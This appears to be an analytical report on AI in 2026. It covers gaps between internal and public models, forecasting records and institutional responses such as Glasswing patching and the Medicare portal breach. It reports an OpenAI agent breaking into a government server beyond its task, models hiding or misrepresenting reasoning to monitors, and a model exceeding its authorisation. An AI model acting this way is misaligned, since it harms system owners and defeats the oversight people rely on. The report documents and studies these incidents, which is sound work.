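Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis but not the more general version that Alpöge also claims. In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize, and according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human yet fully understood the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. A separate human proof of about 900 pages exists in draft, but nobody has confirmed it.

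It is harder to say how much of this achievement belongs to the unreleased model. Alpöge chose the approach, and he says in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He knew the subject extremely well and may have had far more computing power than a customer could afford. To measure the model's own contribution, somebody would have to give the best released Claude the same guidance and budget.

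An employee with an internal model may have more compute and fewer safeguards than the public, as well as a better model. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, guesses that companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users get. In that case, part of the gap would remain even if companies released every model the day its training ended. Understanding AI also doubts that the result means much for other fields, since a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

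### Models held back for safety

Developers keep some models internal because they don't trust them. In late September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The problem was the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities, so a customer who judged OpenAI's abilities by GPT-6 Astra would have had an outdated view of them.

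*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reports that, according to more than two dozen sources, Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

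Two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, and their fears fit what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their own incidents. But the sources are anonymous, the article gives no measurements, and people worried enough to speak to a reporter may not be typical of their colleagues. In their replies, neither company denied that the gap exists. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security work.

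### The gap in months

The dates that companies have disclosed give a rough idea of the delay between a model's existence and its release.

| Model | Earliest known internal date | Public status | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | training finished August 2022 | released March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | staff use from 24 February 2026 | partners only from 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks to partners |
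| GPT-6 Astra | under test by 7 August 2026 | staged release from 3 September 2026 | at least 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | training finished July 2026 | unreleased on 5 November | 3 to 4 months so far |
| Anthropic's "Model 3" | training finished August–September 2026 | unreleased on 5 November | 1 to 3 months so far |
| Anthropic's "Model 4" | training finished September–October 2026 | unreleased on 5 November | up to 2 months so far |
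| OpenAI's mathematics model | result published 8 September 2026 | unreleased on 24 November | at least 11 weeks |

The dates for Models 2 to 4 (METR's codenames) come from The Indian Express. The rows don't all measure the same thing, because training ends before staff get a model and well before the model produces a publishable proof. The delay is still growing for the unreleased models, some of which may never come out. METR also lists a 2022 model that Anthropic never released.

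On these figures, the delay in 2026 was usually one to four months, and nothing suggests that it is longer than it was for GPT-4. But the same delay now covers more progress. If Anthropic used to gain about 15 points a year on its index and now gains 29, a three-month delay now amounts to about 7 points of progress, up from about 4.

Another way to measure the gap is to compare the scores of internal and public models and estimate how long public models would take to make up the difference. dprkay did this for Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, which share dates with public models on METR's chart. The internal versions were ahead by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the current pace. He infers from the shared dates that each pair came from the same pretrained model. If he is right, Anthropic had released a slightly weaker version of each pretrained model and kept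 the stronger one, and the delay in the table overstates the gap.

A three-week lead is hard to reconcile with "far more powerful". The sources may have had later models in mind, such as Model 4, for which dprkay gives no such comparison. They may also care about abilities that the index hardly measures, since a model can be three weeks ahead on average and much further ahead in the one field where it proves new theorems.

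### What the gap does to outsiders' judgement

Governments, customers and most researchers can test only the models they have access to, so they depend on the developer's account of anything newer. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came two weeks after the Anthropic report and went back to evaluating public models.

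Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how a public report can understate how much AI is speeding up a company's research. According to Brinsa's comparison of its two versions, the public one said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private one gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Nothing in the public version was strictly false, but it would have left readers with a much lower number in mind. METR concluded that it "overall understates" the acceleration, KSL reports.

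The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger precautions once AI speeds up the company's research beyond a set threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Outsiders learned this in November, after Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

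The delay also shortens the adaptation buffer, the time others have to prepare. Losing those months might not matter to hospitals if a dangerous ability stayed safely inside the company until release.

An internal model doesn't always stay within the company's own systems, as Hugging Face's experience showed. Staff also tend to give an internal model more access than a customer would, including to the company's code and research computers, and a fault in a model that helps to build its successor could carry over into the next one. Keeping a model in-house protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does little about the model's own behaviour and leaves the developer's staff as the only people who can notice when something goes wrong.

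## How well forecasters anticipated capability gains

METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic, according to thezvi. Many other people have predicted what AI would do by a certain date, and anyone can compare their numerical predictions with the results.

Some forecasters are specialists in AI or in a field it might affect. Others are superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on questions of all kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys both groups, and since 2025 it has run a standing panel on AI. AI Digest, a newsletter, surveyed 421 people about what would happen in 2025. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a detailed scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025.

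| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Question | Central forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest forecasters | August 2021 | Best score on MATH by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | too slow |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Chance of mathematical olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | it happened | too slow |
| AI specialists | 2022 | The same | 8.6% | it happened | too slow |
| AI Digest's respondents | around the end of 2024 | Best score on Cybench (hacking) in 2025 | 62% | 82% | too slow |
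| AI Digest's respondents | around the end of 2024 | Best score on FrontierMath in 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | close |
| AI Digest's respondents | around the end of 2024 | Best score on SWE-bench Verified (programming) in 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | too fast |
| AI Digest's respondents | around the end of 2024 | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too slow |
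| AI Digest's respondents | around the end of 2024 | Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | too fast |
| Biology experts | early 2025 | When a model would match a team of virologists on a laboratory test | after 2030 | April 2025 | too slow |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | too fast |
| Developers in METR's trial | 2025 | Effect of AI tools on the time a task takes | 24% less | 19% more | too fast |
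| Institute's expert panel | late 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | at least 33% | too slow |
| Institute's expert panel | spring 2026 | Longest task with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May | probably too slow |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Chance that AI would speed up AI progress at least 1.7 times by November | under 4% | about 1.7, if METR is right | probably too slow |

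### Scores on benchmarks

MATH is a set of problems from secondary-school competitions. In 2021, when the best model solved about 7% of them, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a forecasting contest with prize money. The contestants expected models to solve about half the problems in 2025, but Google's Minerva reached that level in June 2022. Minerva used chain-of-thought prompting, which Google's researchers published five months after the contestants made their forecasts. In the same contest, forecasters slightly overestimated how well image-recognition systems would cope with deliberately altered pictures.

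The olympiad figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Specialists did better than superforecasters, though still badly. An event with a probability of 8.6% happens about one time in twelve, so a single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting. But the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test.

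The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, seems just as far off. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached the score that the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. But a commenter on the institute's post noted that this set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant solving about two, so the experts were off by about three problems.

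AI Digest's respondents did much better on benchmarks. Their task was easier because they were forecasting only a year ahead, and some could already see the results of OpenAI's o3, which had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. They underestimated scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and Epoch AI found that many had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores there because they would attract scrutiny. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

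### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the method. METR times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, runs each model about eight times on every task, and then fits a curve to the model's results. One way to write the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*),

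where *t* is the time a task takes a person, *p*(*t*) is the model's chance of success, and *k* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon, because a task of that length gives a chance of one half. If *H* is 16 hours and *k* is 0.85, the 80% time horizon is about 3.1 hours.

Understanding AI gives the example of speeding up a trading program by writing custom code for graphics chips, which takes a programmer about eight hours. GPT-2 could do tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that take them about three hours. This doesn't mean that GPT-5 can work alone for three hours, since models usually finish much faster than people. The figures are also imprecise. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time) of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under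 2 hours to more than 20.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans always changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A consistent error in those human times could still make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

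In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts forecast that the best 80% horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so the forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, roughly the average pace from 2019 to 2025. But in January METR (2026) had estimated that the 50% horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. If the 80% horizon grew at that pace, it would reach about 11 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview's result, published before the survey closed, accounted for most of the growth the experts expected for the year.

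By then METR was running out of suitable tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. When a model completes nearly everything, its horizon depends on a handful of the longest tasks, and a little luck on those can change it enormously. In May METR gave Mythos Preview's 50% horizon only as "at least 16 hours", and warned that its task set could not reliably measure anything longer. Adding longer tasks takes a lot of work, because somebody has to spend days or weeks on each one to find out how long it takes.

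Kinniment and colleagues updated the measure in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

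### Developers who thought they were faster

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards they still believed the tools had saved them 20% of their time. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted in advance that the tools would save nearly 40%.

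The first trial had few participants, and they needed less help than someone new to the code. METR repeated the experiment with later tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. METR suspected that the true gain was larger, because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The original slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how current tools affect developers' speed. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which staff estimate how much AI helps them.

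### AI 2027, too fast and then too slow

The scenario AI 2027 describes AI taking over more and more of AI research until progress becomes extremely fast. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, or 75% if the individual predictions are averaged. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The forecasters had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. The AI Futures Project says this was partly because METR had not yet published its developer trial.

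Other forecasters became more cautious during 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Forecasts then moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, moved his median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

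METR's report on Anthropic came out less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use it to calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which puts this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now think AI that can replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

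That is a large revision to base mainly on one report whose best evidence is secret. METR considers it possible that Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before. If so, and if AI caused 80% of the change, AI would have sped up progress by about 1.2 times, and Greenblatt's forecast would have been right.

AI company insiders have generally predicted faster progress than outside experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that most of their expert panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. If the chance were the same each year, it would be about 6% for 2026. Claude's part in the certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis appears to have met the condition in November 2026.

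The insiders' other forecasts may still be wrong. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system able to match leading experts across most intellectual fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance, and the date has not yet arrived.

### Better test scores, little help in the laboratory

Early in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to forecast how AI models would perform on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Most of the experts expected models to need until after 2030 to match a top team of virologists, but OpenAI's o3 did so within months. The mistake was serious because the same experts thought abilities of this kind would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3%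 to 1.5%, according to their median estimates.

AI Digest's respondents also seemed to underestimate the danger. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological and similar weapons to High in 2025, and it did. A model could qualify for that level by giving people with only basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat. Epoch AI concludes that models had met this bar, but the survey question depended on OpenAI's own classification, and OpenAI first applied the High level as a precaution, without definite proof that a model could help a novice that much.

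A trial published in February 2026 tested the effect on novices directly. The research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks resembling the steps of producing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. On the main measure, 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

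So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Newer models may help more. Even so, it would have been badly wrong to infer from o3's virology score that novices could now do the work of virologists.

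### Are effects harder to forecast than scores?

Epoch AI concludes that AI Digest's respondents were mostly right about benchmarks and less reliable about real-world effects. One respondent, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, found that her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high and her revenue forecast was much too low.

Errors in benchmark and revenue forecasts are hard to compare directly because a score can't go above 100%, while revenue has no such limit. Comparing odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, is fairer. For Cybench, the forecast of 62% corresponds to odds of 1.6 and the result of 82% to odds of 4.6, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.8. The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of only 1.9. On MATH in 2021, the error was a factor of seven.

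Forecasters usually underestimated benchmark scores, except on SWE-bench Verified, but their forecasts of AI's effects erred in both directions. Revenue was higher than expected, while public concern and developers' productivity were lower. These effects depend on what customers, voters and colleagues do, as well as on AI capabilities.

Even a correct forecast of a model's score can give the wrong idea of how useful the model is. Mythos Preview had an 80% chance of succeeding at METR's three-hour tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents succeeded on their own at only 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam calculates that the agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes for OpenAI's real work, one thirty-third of what extrapolating METR's measure would give.

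Part of this gap comes from whose working times are used. METR uses times for generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap to about threefold. Naam's 16 minutes is also an estimate, because he adjusted OpenAI's figures to allow for unclear or impossible tasks. OpenAI's agents are improving quickly at real work, since their success rate on those two-to-four-hour tasks was only 23% in March.

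### The date or the kind of ability?

In most of these cases, forecasters anticipated the ability but got the date wrong. They got the ability right partly because the question named it for them. But AI 2027, which chose its own subjects, also did well at anticipating abilities. It said that training a model to program and browse the web would also make it "a good hacker". A year later, Anthropic explained Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software in much the same way.

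That prediction was too vague for a browser maker to work out how many flaws to expect, or when. Even so, someone who took it seriously in April 2025 would have had a year to hire security staff. Getting the date right matters more when preparation takes longer. The biology experts expected to have at least five years to build safeguards, but they had a few months.

Forecasters are worse at anticipating which parts of a job AI will learn first. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A forecast of how well AI will do "AI research" averages over such differences, so a manager who relied on it could assign agents the tasks they do badly.

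### The questions nobody asks

People retell the MATH forecast far more often than the one about altered pictures from the same contest, because an error of 38 points is more striking than an error of four. A forecast for 2030 that is too slow can be proved wrong as soon as progress passes it, as happened almost at once to the panel's LiveCodeBench forecast, but one that is too fast can't be proved wrong until 2030. Counting the failures so far therefore overstates the share of forecasts that were too slow. Some questions are never resolved, such as AI Digest's question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion, a category the company dropped during the year.

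Survey writers also need questions that someone can settle later, so they prefer to ask about abilities that already have a benchmark. None of the surveys asked whether hundreds of supposedly isolated agents would find one another and divide up an attack on a real company. Such omissions don't count as forecasting errors, so the record makes forecasters look better prepared than they were. Forecasters can't name an ability they haven't imagined, but they could estimate how often such abilities turn up. A survey could ask, for example, whether a developer will report that its next model has a dangerous ability the developer had no test for.

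## How institutions have coped so far

Governments, banks and software maintainers can cope without a good forecast if they learn of a new ability early and have the means and time to respond before it spreads.

### Patching after Project Glasswing

Cyber defence is the best-documented case. Most software companies learned on 7 April what Claude Mythos Preview could do, six weeks after Anthropic's staff first got the model. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners in Project Glasswing had used it to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

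Some companies quickly fixed flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. Business customers who scanned their own code with a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

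Patching went much more slowly in open-source software, which is free to use and often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and keeps a public dashboard of the results (Anthropic, 2026). Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserves some of the dashboard's figures from May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
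| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and released about 23 patches a week. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog, even if no more reports arrived.

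That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports don't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check, so some are false alarms. Others describe flaws that someone had already found, or that a maintainer considers too minor to fix. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those fixes.

Many of the reports were also recent, so a fairer measure counts only the older ones. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. If all 629 patches fixed flaws from that group, maintainers would have patched 39% of them after more than five months. The true share is probably lower, because some patches must have fixed newer flaws. The software industry usually allows 90 days between the discovery of a flaw and its publication.

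Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws it had reported. The average presumably covers only those 75, and maintainers may well have patched the easiest ones first. It therefore doesn't reliably show how long a typical flaw stays open, though it is a good measure of how fast a maintainer can work.

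### Too many reports to check

Finding flaws is now much easier than checking them. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws Anthropic had found, and several maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. On 8 October Anthropic introduced a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This removes a bottleneck at Anthropic but gives more work to maintainers, who were already short of time.

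Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and had reviewed 34 by 6 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). He found that 19 of those were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are real, but that figure covers only what the outside firms checked. Curl is also an unusually clean program, so a larger share of what a scanner flags in it will be false.

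Patrick Garrity, a researcher at a security company, is the project's harshest critic. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed public ledger and calls the numbers damning. But the ledger seems to be badly out of date. Garrity found 442 officially numbered flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed, and Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches. His criticism of the growing backlog holds whichever figure is right.

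Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that private reporting worked, since maintainers had a chance to fix most of these flaws before attackers learned of them. His list also omits most of the thousands of unpatched flaws that Anthropic still keeps secret.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic refuses to release details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic has since published details of the open-source flaws whose disclosure period has ended, so outsiders can now check part of the record. They still can't check the 10,000 flaws from May, because Anthropic has not said how many its partners fixed in total.

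A patch protects only the people who install it, and they usually can't start until it is public. In late October governments and companies were rushing to fix critical flaws in a widely used web programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. These appear to be the PHP flaws, one of which a security researcher had identified with OpenAI's tools on 11 August. If so, the specialists knew for about eleven weeks before most website owners had to respond. Such secrecy keeps attackers from learning about flaws, but it also means that a small firm has to do all its work after the patch is released.

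### Who got a warning and who got the model

American financial authorities reacted on the first day. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell briefed the chief executives of five systemically important banks on Mythos Preview, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risk and were taking precautions.

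The briefing of bank CEOs by Bessent and Powell is the clearest success in getting a warning out quickly, though luck helped. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting and said the bankers were already in town for other meetings. Regional banks and credit unions had to learn of the danger from the news. The briefing was private, so it is also unclear what the five banks did next. The closest thing to a published result is Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview helping an unnamed partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

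Other organisations got a general warning within days, though most of them did not have access to the model. In IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, predicts that security teams will "likely be overwhelmed" by patches and AI-discovered flaws, and says that current patching routines "were not built for this environment".

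Access widened over the following months. In June about 150 more organisations joined the project, including the US government. In August Anthropic let business customers have their code scanned by a newer model, Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that customers see the results but can't use the model directly. This is a sensible compromise, because a list of flaws in a hospital's own software is much more useful to the hospital than to anyone else. Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security.

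A hospital still has to fix the vulnerabilities in its systems. Jessica Ji of the research centre CSET says in IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings* that operators of critical infrastructure find patching "really, really difficult", and that it is unclear how much organisations with fewer resources will benefit. She also asks whether AI companies should decide who joins partnerships like Glasswing.

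In May, the Australian government told its agencies to expect a "vulnerability storm", in which frontier AI makes known flaws and old systems more dangerous. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the government also told them they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected, and should instead fix long-neglected basics. An AI agent got into one of the agencies' websites about a month later.

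### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, had a website where researchers could look up total spending on treatments and medicines. As part of a test, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After the agent failed to get non-public data from another government body, it turned to the Medicare site and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password.

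In November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the response. The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on those documents.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
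| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

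Some early reports gave a different date. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), for instance, reports that Albanese dated the breach to 18 July. The tabled documents, which are better evidence, date it to June.

The agent read some non-public statistics and parts of the server's internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read anyone's medical or personal records. The agency rated the incident's impact as "low", which fairly describes what happened but understates the flaw. The agent also created a small test file on the server, so an attacker who found the same flaw might have done real damage.

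Services Australia didn't know about the breach for 83 days, and it closed the portal five days after it found out. Australia's security agencies had not noticed the breach either. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

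OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident in its own records. It did so by reviewing billions of training and test runs, which nobody outside the company could have done. By early October the review was costing more than $500,000 a day, and OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world that its agents had affected them.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse. Kwon said that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but conceded that it should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face faster, making it public a day after it started working with that company. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI explains that it treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, and that it had historically treated misbehaviour by models as a research question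 to publish on. The Medicare breach was both a security incident and misbehaviour by a model, and the company's slowness suggests that its staff had no clear rule for such cases.

In mid-September, OpenAI promised to publish incidents within six business days when they are ready for disclosure, and within twelve when they need a minor investigation. If the longer limit had applied from 12 August, the Medicare breach would have become public by 28 August, 13 days before the agency received its email. However, OpenAI still decides which incidents are ready.

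### How the government handled the news

OpenAI sent its notice to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff check it once a day, and they opened the email on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began testing the flaw on Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday and closed the portal that evening, which is quite a good technical response to an email from a sender they didn't know.

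News of the breach spread more slowly within the government. A briefing for the minister on 18 September stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. Less than eight weeks later, the government cited the breach as a reason to propose a new regulator. Officials also wanted to control when the public heard about it. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement.

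Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, but his own agency has also been slow to report breaches. An audit found that Services Australia reported 165 serious data breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. The agency sent 117 of those reports 50 or more days after it learned of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Those breaches could involve personal information, which the Medicare portal did not hold, so a delay could do more harm.

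Earlier checks had given a mixed picture of how prepared the agencies were. In a 2023 survey by the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, 25% of federal bodies rated themselves at level two on a maturity scale of zero to three for eight basic defences. TechRepublic's *Is Australia's Public Sector Ready for a Major Cyber Security Incident?* also reports that 82% had an incident response plan and that 69% of those, or about 57% of all the bodies, used it at least every two years.

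These are self-assessments from three years before the breach, and they don't measure how an agency would cope with an AI agent. But a separate audit in June 2024 found that Services Australia's handling of cyber incidents was only partly effective and the agency was not well placed to recover from a serious one. Kwon said the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated", so the government's advice in May 2026 to fix the basics was probably right, but an agency that had neglected them for years couldn't fix them in a month.

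### What public evaluators could see

Governments learn about new abilities partly from reports that gather the published evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* has a full edition each year, and in 2025 it added shorter updates between editions because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. The 2026 edition came out in February, two months before Mythos Preview, so a minister who relied only on the annual editions would have had to wait about ten months to read about that model.

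Testing bodies can assess models much sooner if companies give them access before public release. AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview in April and was testing a newer version by May. Its results gave other countries independent evidence of what the model could do. The US government gained access through the June expansion of Project Glasswing.

The access that AI companies give outsiders can be temporary or narrow. METR went back to testing public models after its eleven weeks at Anthropic, and OpenAI let outside investigators examine only one week of the events around Hugging Face. A company can also give access to one government but not another.

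Australia's AI Safety Institute, founded in early 2026, had no part in the first nine days of the government's response to the Medicare breach. On the ninth day, a member of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had involved the institute, and added that they would "get asked when they were advised". The cybersecurity staff had prioritized verifying and repairing the flaw. That was reasonable for an ordinary break-in, but the institute was set up to understand why an agent with a research task would break into a website.

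### Laws and their dates

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The Commission can therefore act on a model whose abilities nobody foresaw when the law was written, without waiting for new legislation.

The EU has been slower with its rules on high-risk uses of AI. It postponed the rules for areas such as hiring and credit to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028. The delay matters to patients whose hospital uses an AI diagnostic tool, but it has little effect on whether someone can use a frontier model to attack the hospital.

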